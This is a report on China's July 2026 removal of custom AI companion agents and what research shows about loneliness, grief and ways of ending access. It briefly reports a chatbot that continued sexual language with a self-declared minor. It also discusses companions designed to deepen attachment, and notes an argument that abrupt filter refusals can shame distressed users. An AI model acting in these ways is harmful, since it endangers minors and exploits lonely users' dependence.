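The Character.AI study is the closest match, but few of its participants had a comparable relationship. Of the 331 people still using chatbots at the end of the study, 3.6% (about 12 people) described the chatbots as romantic or intimate partners. That is far too few to draw reliable conclusions about AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

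Zhao and colleagues found that when people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more, relative to the comparison group, among those who had held an account for longer than among newer users. The number of hours they normally spent on it each day made no difference. This does not show that long-standing companion users would gain the most from losing their companions, because the ChatGPT users were giving up help with tasks. They had also agreed to the break, were paid for it and knew it would end in two weeks, none of which was true of Doubao's users.

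The four 2026 studies drew their participants from North America, Britain and Australia, so their findings may not apply to China. A young worker who has moved to a Chinese city where she knows nobody may have fewer people to turn to than a Canadian student in a hall of residence, or she may have different ones, such as colleagues in a company dormitory.

The research therefore suggests only that long-term custom agents probably comforted their users from day to day, and that some users plausibly became lonelier over time, especially those who talked for hours and saw few people. These studies don't show what share of users became lonelier. Researchers could have learned more from the shutdown, which removed Doubao's agents but not Maoxiang's, but only if someone had measured loneliness in both groups of users before July.

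## What losing a companion does, and what softens it

Companies had altered or closed AI companions many times before the Chinese shutdown, and researchers have studied how users in other countries reacted. Distress rises quickly after such a loss. Much of the grief seems to come from the ending itself, but how the company handles it also matters, and practical help may ease distress more than advance notice alone. We don't know how long the harm lasts, because no study has followed the same users for months.

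### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Users could still talk to their companions, but the companions now answered sexual advances with "let's change the subject", and some users called them cold or lobotomised.

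De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022. The share of posts mentioning mental-health problems rose fivefold, from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts), but most of the people complaining did not describe such a problem.

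The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, lower than for a pet (75) but higher than for a favourite car, app or game character. The users were recruited from Replika's online communities, so their predictions probably overstate what a typical user would feel.

Soulmate, another companion app, closed completely later in 2023, after about a week's notice. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Most found the closure both an emotional and a technical event, and they often described it as a death. Many tried to recreate their companion on another service. According to Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Banks found that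 users who thought of the companion as bound to the app were more likely to grieve the loss as a permanent death.

OpenAI twice removed GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users treated as a friend. The company replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days after protests. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

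Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts, written in the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user, mourning an AI friend called Hugh, wrote "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes a Japanese user who cried all morning. In *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media*, Yang reports that Chinese users have written eulogies for partners altered by updates.

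Lai also tested whether complaints about losing a choice went together with grief. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language of compulsion, such as "forced", 52% included demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The 52% figure is rough because the sample is so small. These posts were no more likely than the rest to express grief or betrayal. This suggests that imposing a change makes people angrier about their rights without necessarily making them sadder about the companion.

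The second removal came with about two weeks' notice, and users protested more. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts carrying the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting rose quickly after the retirement announcement and peaked around the retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship. Only 2.3% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them.

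These figures do not show that notice made things worse, because users had already spent six months organising and the announcement gave them a decision to fight. The number of posts also measures protest better than suffering. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has checked only some of that sorting against other coders, so the percentages are provisional.

### When an ending feels final

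In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, published in February 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked why users reacted so differently to similar events. They gathered 307,717 readable posts from five Reddit communities, including ones for Character.AI, Replika and AI boyfriends. They used a language model to pick out 86,551 that might describe losing or leaving a companion. They then read about 800 posts in batches, building categories from what users wrote, and stopped when two more batches added nothing new.

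The paper's figure of more than 80,000 posts about endings is probably too high. That is 28% of the collection, but when two of the researchers read 500 random posts themselves, only 10% were about endings, which would put the total at about 31,000. The error matters little to the main findings, which come from the posts that people read.

Users who named their companion, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or relative tended to write about heartbreak, while those who treated it more like a tool complained about poor service. Many of the attached users also saw the companion as separate from the company's software. When an update changed its behaviour, they believed the real companion was still there and the company had trapped it.

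Users who believed the loss might not be permanent had a reason to keep trying to rescue their companion. They rewrote prompts, looked for ways around safety filters and moved old conversations to other services. One user kept loading saved letters and memories into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". The user called this an addiction and couldn't stop. Users who believed the loss was permanent were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

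People who ended the relationship themselves also seemed to reach closure more easily. One made it a rule not to send a last message or look for a replacement character, and stressed the importance of support from other people. Another had realised through conversations with a companion that they were transgender, and left to live more openly offline. But choosing to leave could still hurt. A married father who deleted an app because he was spending too much time in its fantasy world said he felt empty and broken.

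This doesn't show that companies can help users simply by making an ending final. Someone who decides to leave is probably readier to let go than someone whose companion disappears. Acceptance may also be as much a result of feeling better as a cause of it. The researchers saw what people wrote at one moment, mostly in English, and could not follow them afterwards.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues seems at first to contradict the finding about finality. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update, which some were told had made their companion cold and uninterested. In that group, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when users couldn't return to the old version and 39 when they could. Among people told that nothing had changed, it averaged 8 without that option and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made them suspicious.

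Both findings can be right. An option that actually restores the old companion removes much of the loss, but people who hope to rebuild it from fragments can keep trying for months. Most of Doubao's users could only hope to rebuild, because the original agents were gone.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for better endings:

- **Closure:** Make endings explicit, and let users begin them.
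- **Restoration:** Give users room to mourn, then help them turn to the rest of their lives.
- **Practice:** Present role-play as rehearsal for dealing with people, with fictional characters clearly marked.
- **Relatedness:** Encourage contact with friends and family throughout.

They illustrate these with screens in which the companion is a cloud, which they chose because clouds form and disperse. On one screen, the app suggests ending the relationship with the companion after a socially anxious user contacts a friend. On another, the user writes a message to a real person. Nobody has tested whether the designs work.

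Most of these designs also need to be in place long before the ending. A company closing a service in twelve days can't go back and tell users from the start that the companion was temporary. The designs also assume that users have someone to write to. The researchers accept that some don't, and that people who face stigma may be able to speak openly only to a companion.

### Whether notice or practical help makes more difference

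Do and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the harm comes from the ending or from the way a company carries it out. They identified 30 disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026 and had enough Reddit data to measure 19. The data included about 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to classify whether each post or comment expressed anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts or other distress. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes unrelated to companions.

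After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. If 2 posts in 100 had expressed anxiety before, about 2.2 would afterwards. The odds rose by 6% for stress and about 12% for suicidal expression, although the uncertainty range for the last figure includes no change. These shifts are small across whole communities, but they could hide severe distress in a few people, since most members of a large forum may not have cared about the change.

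The researchers then compared disruptions that took away something users relied on to sustain the relationship, such as the character itself or romantic conversation, with disruptions that left the relationship intact. The immediate rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger after the first kind, and the rise for loneliness was 35% larger, which is evidence that the end of the relationship itself hurts users.

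The way a company handled the ending also mattered. When it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or move to another service, the immediate rise in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger, though the plausible range is very wide, from about 7% to 108%. Poor notice made no reliable difference at first. Signs of depression grew faster in the following days when notice was poor, but the range of uncertainty includes no effect.

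With only 19 events, it is hard to separate the effect of practical help from other differences between closures. A company that provides an export tool may also have calmer users or a less serious change to announce. The study also scored notice and help only as present or absent, and counted Soulmate's one week as adequate notice. By the same standard, Doubao's shutdown would probably pass on both, even though saving a long history there was slow. The results therefore can't show whether twelve days is enough or how good an export tool needs to be.

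### How long the distress lasts

Some of the effects that Do and colleagues measured faded within the two weeks they studied. The extra loneliness after closures without practical help declined at a rate that would eliminate it in about ten days. That is encouraging, but the decline was measured in forum posts, and users may stop posting because they feel better, have joined another forum, or have given up on talking about it.

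The Replika study's data ended on 28 February, 25 days after the change, before the increase in negative posts had clearly ended. Negativity was above its earlier level on nearly every day the researchers examined. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbots and relationships, reports that the increase persisted for close to a month, but this doesn't show that users had recovered by then.

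The studies by Lai, Wu and Banks can't show whether people recovered or suffered lasting harm. The posts Lai studied cover nine days. Wu's continue for more than six weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, but they show how much people posted under a hashtag and little about how any one of them was coping. Banks collected answers only around the time of Soulmate's closure.

To find out how losing a companion affects people, researchers would have to question the same users before an app closes and again several months later, including those who had stopped posting. They would also need to ask about life outside the app, because someone who still misses a companion after a year might be seeing more of their friends, while someone who has stopped mourning might have found another chatbot.

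### Six ways to end access

Companies have options besides keeping a companion forever or deleting it overnight. No trial has tested any of the six options below with people losing a companion they had known for years.

| Way of ending | What it could relieve | What it could prolong | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate closure | Exposure to a dangerous chatbot | Shock, and attempts to get the companion back | Distress observed after Replika's change; the benefit is reasoning |
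| Notice with an archive | Surprise, and fear of losing the record | Dread beforehand, and constant rereading | Mixed evidence for notice; none for archives alone |
| Export of data | Loss of shared memories | Repeated attempts at rebuilding | Do and colleagues on practical help in general; users' accounts of the risk |
| Transfer of the character | Loss of the relationship | Dependence, or disappointment with a poor copy | An imagined scenario about restoring the original; users' accounts |
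| Farewell period | Regret at never saying goodbye | A painful parting | Reasoning and untested designs |
| Daily limits that fall in steps | A sudden gap in the day | Preoccupation with the remaining time | Reasoning |

Immediate closure is easiest to defend when a chatbot is doing serious harm. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, one user told a chatbot that they were underage and it kept using sexual language. That should stop immediately, without a farewell period. But a company can end a harmful kind of conversation without removing the whole companion, and explain what it is doing.

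Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, make a related argument about single conversations. When a safety filter suddenly cuts off someone who is upset, they argue, the person may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help. They suggest that the chatbot acknowledge the person's feelings, explain its limits, change direction gradually and point to other help. The paper is conceptual and offers no data, so it can't show how often a refusal does harm. But its suggestions take little effort to adopt and would also improve the message a user sees when a companion closes.

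An exported file gives users more control than an archive, even when both hold the same words. Doubao's archive had its own closing date in October, which gave users a second deadline to worry about. An exported file stays with the user, who can put it away and return to it years later. Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, gave users tools to export their conversations when it turned towards business customers. But some people may use the file to start the same loss over again, as the user with the saved letters did.

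Transfer is more useful to someone who wants the relationship to continue than to someone who needs it to end. Its value also depends on what users think the companion is. One person in Lai's study wrote of their companion, Rui, that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", so copying the chats to another model would not have helped. When funding collapsed, the makers of Moxie, a robot companion for children, went further than most by releasing software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company. Families still faced emotional and technical difficulties, according to research that Do and colleagues cite.

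A farewell period would have given Li Linlin the goodbye she said she never had. It is unlikely to remove the grief, since the Kunming postgraduate who spent a last day reminiscing with her companion still mourned him afterwards. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that companions have no natural ending, and mentions that some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left without dying. A similar story might suit some users, but others would find it insulting. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which Wu counts among the company statements that fed the controversy.

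### Character.AI and falling daily limits

Character.AI came closest to a gradual withdrawal. After the suicide of a 14-year-old user and strong legal pressure, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed access on 25 November. They had at least 25 days' notice, about twice what Doubao gave its users.

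It is hard to judge whether Character.AI's daily limit softened the final cut-off. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that several users called the ban "absolute hell", but they found little discussion of measures aimed at minors, possibly because young people were reluctant to reveal their age. Do and colleagues list Character.AI's restrictions among the disruptions but don't report the limit's effect separately. There was also no comparable group of teenagers who lost access without a daily limit first.

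Some young people in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* accepted the need for protection but objected to losing everything. They said many teenagers used companions for comfort and creativity, and they preferred targeted restrictions. Others may have avoided the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, notes that signing up with a false age was easy. A stepped withdrawal for adults would have a similar weakness, because a user who reaches the limit on one app can open another.

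A single limit for everyone also affects users unevenly. If the limit is two hours a day, someone who chats for five hours immediately loses three. Someone who chats for one hour notices no change until the last day, when the companion disappears as suddenly as it would have without a limit.

A proportional schedule would avoid this. If the company halved each person's time every week, the five-hour user would go to two and a half hours, then an hour and a quarter, then just under 40 minutes. The one-hour user would go to 30 minutes, then 15, then about eight. Both would have three weeks to notice which parts of the day felt empty and find something else to do. This resembles Zhang Yuanyuan's advice to reduce dependence gradually, though the company would set the pace, not the user.

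*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) explains why a slower ending might help. People who lose someone often have some preparation, such as an illness, a move to another city or a gradual loss of contact, or they can hope to meet again. The paper argues that company-made separations offer none of these. That is too sweeping, because Soulmate announced its closure and GPT-4o's users got the model back for six months. But the paper is right that companies rarely let contact taper off.

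Gradually reducing time limits could also backfire. A person with 15 minutes left may spend the day thinking about them, and the shrinking allowance could make the companion seem more precious. A timer that ends the conversation could be dangerous for someone using a chatbot during a crisis. Any such scheme would need an exception for emergencies and a way to reach human help, and a company should test it with volunteers before imposing it on millions of people.

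### Is advance notice enough?

The Measures require notice where possible but set no minimum period. The most direct evidence that notice helps comes from an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite. People who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than those whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the difference was larger among more attached participants. However, an interaction set up for an experiment is very different from two years of nightly conversation, and Soulmate's users described losing their companions as a death despite a week's warning.

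Advance notice alone is therefore not enough for people who are strongly attached. They learn when the companion will go, but notice doesn't help them save their memories, say goodbye or find support. People can also miss the announcement, as Zhan Wei apparently did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that companions could mention the coming change during conversations, which would reach the people who use them most.

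Users still need notice, because they can't do any of the other things without time. A reasonable minimum would be several weeks' warning inside the chat, a one-click export and details of where to find human help, which would cover much of what Chen Yu and Ma Lingyan asked for. The evidence for practical help is limited, but these steps cost little and are unlikely to deepen anyone's dependence much. Transfer and long farewells carry more risk of deepening it, so companies could make them optional. China's regulator may not need a new rule to ask for the minimum, since Article 10 already makes providers responsible for safety when a service ends.

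## Whether people or other chatbots take the companion's place

The benefits clinicians hoped limits would bring depend on what users do with the time they get back. If a lonely person spends it with friends, or finds a counsellor who helps, losing a companion may leave them better off. If they just open another app, they have lost a familiar character and little else has changed. Reporters have described in some detail how users switched apps after 15 July, but they found out much less about whether anyone saw more or fewer people.

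### Where Doubao's users went

On the afternoon of 15 July, people could still open recommended agents in Doubao and Qwen, but they could no longer create new ones in Doubao. By evening Doubao's agent tab was gone, according to 新京报's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026). Economic Observer had already called users' rush to save their companions a silent mass migration.

ByteDance directed users of Doubao's AI companions to Maoxiang, but many resisted. 娱乐资本论's *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周* (2026) reports that they filled Maoxiang's app-store pages with one-star reviews from 4 July. A user called Zoe had exported more than a year of chats but didn't know what to do with the file. She compared starting again in a paid app to raising a stranger from scratch. An existing Maoxiang user thought such complaints unfair because the app is free to use, people can earn credits by watching advertisements, and any new character takes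 time to get to know.

Rumours made the decision harder. Some users believed that ByteDance had closed the agents to send traffic to Maoxiang. When 娱乐资本论 contacted people whose comments had circulated as evidence, most said they had copied the text from somebody else. Other users heard that the closure was only temporary and refused to move their data, according to 冷杉RECORD. They risked losing their chats as well as their companions, because Doubao's archive was due to close in October.

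Smaller companies saw an opportunity, and Xingye and other apps offered "one-click move" tools and promised users that they would never lose contact again. One person who moved to Xingye took this as proof that AI companionship had not been banned outright, which is a more accurate reading of the Measures than many headlines gave. The same user no longer trusted big companies and liked that small ones were at least willing to take people in.

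Someone who replaces a lost companion with another company's product may lose that one too, because no company can guarantee that a companion will always be there. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October, when it still had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). The company expected to complete a sale by early December and might close if it found no buyer. Users would be able to export their data, but the company did not promise that their characters could continue elsewhere. 爱范儿 points out that the most devoted users cost the most to serve because they hold the longest conversations, and that many of them are young and can't pay much.

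A few users tried to avoid this by rebuilding their companions in programs on their own computers. Dozens of people who followed Xue Hanlin's free instructions reported that it had worked. They are few, but they may be some of the most attached users. The Measures apply to services offered to the public, so they probably don't cover these private programs. Such a program won't necessarily remind its user to take a break after two hours, and no provider is obliged to contact anyone if the user writes about suicide.

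Others gave up their companions instead of moving them. The restaurant owner in Shandong decided not to rebuild her companion because she thought he would no longer be the same, even with his memories. In late July, one young man posted a screenshot showing that he had ordered 500 grams of fresh cow dung for delivery to the platform founder's address.

Complaint totals don't measure how common any of these reactions were. 新京报 found 344 complaints about agents on one complaints site by 15 July, but some came from customers of other apps. One of them had paid for an "AI girlfriend" with unlimited chat, then learned that this now required a more expensive membership. The figure of nearly a thousand by mid-August includes complaints from a different site, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure how fast anger grew.

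The easiest replacement was the ordinary Doubao assistant, because people could confide in it without changing apps, and a great many already did. Li Huan, a marketing consultant in Beijing, told Beijing Review about talking to an AI voice assistant for an hour after work each day, because a day of office relationships left no energy for people. A user who switched from a custom AI boyfriend to the ordinary assistant would still count as one Doubao user, so the app's monthly total would not show the switch.

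### App usage after July

*字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026), an October business article by DT商业观察, gives no sign of the jump in Maoxiang's audience that should have followed if Doubao's users had moved there in very large numbers. Citing the data firm 点点数据, it puts Maoxiang's monthly users at between one and two million for most of the time since the app's launch in 2024, with a peak above three million. The total fell during 2025 and then roughly levelled off over the past year.

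If one per cent of Doubao's monthly users (nearly four million people) had moved to Maoxiang and stayed, Maoxiang's audience would have almost tripled. It would have doubled even on the higher June figure that The Next Web reported from another tracker. Either well under one per cent of Doubao's users were strongly attached, or most of those who were went somewhere else or gave up.

The figures don't rule out a smaller migration. A few hundred thousand people could have arrived while others left, and a jump in July that faded by September might not show up in a yearly trend described as stable. People also scattered across Xingye, smaller apps, foreign chatbots and their own computers, so no single app's total would show the whole movement.

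Figures for time spent in the app are also inconclusive. Maoxiang's users averaged 14.8 minutes a day in July, compared with 11.6 for Doubao, according to data from the research firm 易观千帆 cited by DT商业观察. But the July average covers two weeks before the shutdown and two weeks after it. It is also a poor measure of use among the people this debate concerns. A 30-year-old Maoxiang user who goes by Hanjiang chatted with her characters for several hours on working days and up to ten on days off.

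Maoxiang makes money from attachment more directly than Doubao did. Membership costs 25 yuan a month. Users can also buy credits, at 100 for one yuan, to read a character's diary and social posts or turn their chats into a novel. Most payments are so small that people barely notice them, but Hanjiang once spent nearly 500 yuan in a month, and another user, Beibei, spent almost 1,000 yuan in three months. Beibei disliked how the app had changed but couldn't bear to leave a few favourite characters.

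Charging might lead some people to ration their chats, which a clinician would welcome. But a company that charges users each time they see more of a character's life has a reason to make them want more, so Amy Sutton's criticism of products built to retain people applies more strongly here than to a free feature inside a general assistant. Users who switched after the shutdown may have gone from depending on one product to depending on a more expensive one.

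Some long-standing Maoxiang users also left for reasons unrelated to the Measures. Li Lianyou, a student preparing for postgraduate entrance exams, found that the writing had become bland and switched to Google's chatbot, Gemini. Li's decision shows that a person can tire of one AI companion and still replace it with another chatbot. Hanjiang quit after customer service ignored her request to refund two yuan's worth of credits, and paid someone about 200 yuan to export her novels.

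### The October deadline and what came back

Doubao users had until 15 October to save their records. 爱范儿 and Sixth Tone both wrote about the deadline before it passed, so their articles don't show whether ByteDance kept to the date or what it did with the data.

By then users could move some material to Maoxiang, but a character's way of talking also depends on the underlying model, hidden instructions, safety rules and how the app chooses which memories to retrieve. If any of these changes, a character with the same name and history can sound different. Sixth Tone reported that Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers were not connected, which made users suspicious of the transfer from the start.

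Many users had hoped the companies would bring companions back. In late July, users were discussing how to pressure the companies to do so, according to The Information's *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China* (2026). The platforms had not responded publicly by mid-August. News coverage up to early December gives no sign that Doubao or Qwen had restored custom agents, almost five months after removing them.

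On 24 November, Doubao opened an invitation-only test of Xiaodou, a personal assistant. 北京日报's *豆包“上新”，个人AI助力“小豆”开启公测* (2026) presents it as a tool for handling everyday tasks continuously and without waiting to be asked. *豆包正式发布个人AI助理产品“小豆”* (2026), a news flash from 蓝鲸新闻, also stresses that Xiaodou acts on what it remembers about the user.

Xiaodou is an assistant that books hotels, remembers people and contacts them first. The last two qualities helped make custom agents attractive, though Xiaodou is not a companion and does not bring back users' old characters. Users turned English-tutor chatbots into boyfriends, and some will presumably try the same with Xiaodou. If their conversations become emotional and continuing, the exemption for work assistants will no longer apply, and ByteDance will face the problem it had in July.

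### What help people could offer

The need for human help is clearest for minors, because they can't lawfully move to another virtual partner. An Xu, a 15-year-old in Shanghai who spoke to The Information under a pseudonym, had relied on a Doubao companion to cope with loneliness and saw it as family, "even as a lover". Before the shutdown she expected her feelings to "get much worse". A good policy would have had a relative, teacher or counsellor ready to talk to her.

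China was already trying to expand such help. In March, the National Health Commission, the Communist Party's Society Work Department and 23 other authorities issued a plan to improve mental health services and crisis intervention. Under the plan, Beijing Review reports, mental health services would become part of wider social governance, including national programmes for public safety and public health. The magazine describes the system as still being built.

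The plan came out about a month before the final Measures and four months before the shutdown, so it can't have been a response to users losing their companions. Its aims are general and don't single out these users. They would presumably use the same services as everyone else, which could work well if staff take the loss seriously. Someone grieving for a chatbot will probably stop talking to a counsellor who laughs at them.

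China also has a national psychological support hotline, 12356, introduced in 2025. It makes sense for someone in a crisis, and Doubao could easily have put the number in its closure notice. But it is a poor replacement for a companion that asked about dinner every evening, because people don't usually call a crisis line to talk about a dull day at work.

Private counselling is expensive compared with an app. Xiaoshui, the ChatGPT user who tried two human counsellors, paid 800 yuan for the second attempt, enough for 32 months of Maoxiang membership. This is one person's bill and not a typical price, but even 200 yuan would buy eight months. Counsellors are also in limited supply, since most people with counselling certificates don't practise regularly.

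Even an excellent counsellor can't replace all the hours spent with a companion. Someone who talked to one for an hour every night loses seven hours of conversation a week, and weekly therapy replaces about one. At best, a counsellor can use that hour to help the person find other company. This takes longer than the twelve days Doubao gave, and it may not work for someone like Li Huan, who has people around but is too tired to talk to them.

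Having friends also doesn't guarantee having someone to confide in. Cheng Lu, a user interviewed in 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), learned about her companion from a friend who liked the same television character. Yet when family, studies and friendships were all going badly, she felt she could tell only the AI. A club or a sports team might have given her more company but no one to confide in.

### Changing apps and seeing people

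People who leave Doubao may see their friends more, less or as often as before, whichever app they use next. The reporters who followed users into August and September asked mainly about the lost companion and its replacement. They didn't measure loneliness or count meetings with other people, so their interviews can only suggest how either changed.

Press accounts give little sign that people take the companion's place. A month after the shutdown, the restaurant owner had given up AI companions altogether, but 冷杉RECORD doesn't mention a new confidant. Sixth Tone doesn't mention one for Wang in Hebei or the postgraduate from Kunming either, though a reporter writing about grief is unlikely to seek out someone who has found new company.

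The clearest new human contact came from the protest, which brought users together with strangers who had also lost their companions. It is unclear whether any of them became friends, and a group formed to get companions back might also keep its members thinking about the ones they lost.

Confiding in AI does not necessarily replace confiding in people. DT商业观察 cites a 2025 survey by the Japanese company Dentsu of 1,000 people who used conversational AI at least weekly. Nearly 65% were willing to share their feelings with AI, almost the same as the share who would do so with a close friend, and slightly more than with their mother. Many were evidently willing to do both. The survey measured willingness and took place in Japan, so it doesn't show how Chinese users divide their time. But it makes an automatic return to friends after a shutdown less likely, because people who were already confiding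 in friends have no missing conversations to resume.

### What a usable comparison would need

The obvious approach is to compare people who lost a custom agent on Doubao with similar people who kept one on Maoxiang, and measure loneliness in both groups before and after July.

The comparison group is necessary partly because the shutdown fell in the summer holidays, when students are away from their classmates, and they went back to school six weeks later. A survey of Doubao's student users alone might find more loneliness in August and less in October, and the researchers could easily mistake this seasonal change for an effect of the shutdown followed by a recovery.

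The first measurement would also have to be taken early. Wu Han, another user interviewed by 中国新闻周刊, noticed in April that her agent, a "gentle older sister", had turned cold and was refusing hugs because she was too young. Wu guessed that the platform had begun adjusting to the new rules. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its agents in June, and from early July Doubao's users were dreading the loss of theirs. A baseline from the week before the shutdown would include many people who were already upset.

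Researchers would have to keep each person in their original group. If they counted a Doubao user who moved to Maoxiang in July as a Maoxiang user in August, people who had lost a companion would end up in the group meant to represent those who hadn't. Maoxiang's own users would also have had a disrupted summer, since the Measures applied to their app from the same day. A self-described minor complained to a site checked by 新京报 that another app had restricted a paid companion during "compliance adjustments". Because the rules affected both groups, researchers would learn something from the comparison about removing companions, but almost nothing about whether the Measures themselves reduce loneliness.

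A study would need many participants to detect a change in loneliness. The experiments on chatbots and loneliness found effects of around 0.1 standard deviations. Under a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group for a good chance of detecting an effect is about 16 divided by the square of its size, which here means 1,600 people in each group. Measuring everyone's loneliness beforehand would reduce that number, and dropouts would raise it. Interviews with a dozen users can't detect a change this small, whether loneliness rises or falls.

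The questionnaire should ask separately about time with chatbots, time with people in person, whether the person has someone to confide in, and whether they sought professional help. Someone who switches to Maoxiang may also start seeing a counsellor, which a record of app use alone would not show. Hotline calls alone would be hard to interpret because an increase might mean that more people were desperate or that more of them had found the number.

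Researchers who start now would have to ask users how lonely they were in the spring, and people who miss a companion may remember the months with it as happier than they were. An existing survey that measured the same people's loneliness before April would be much better, if it could identify those who had used custom agents. ByteDance, which runs both Doubao and Maoxiang, may be able to work out how many of Doubao's most frequent agent users later opened Maoxiang and how long they stayed, but its records can't show whether they also called a friend.
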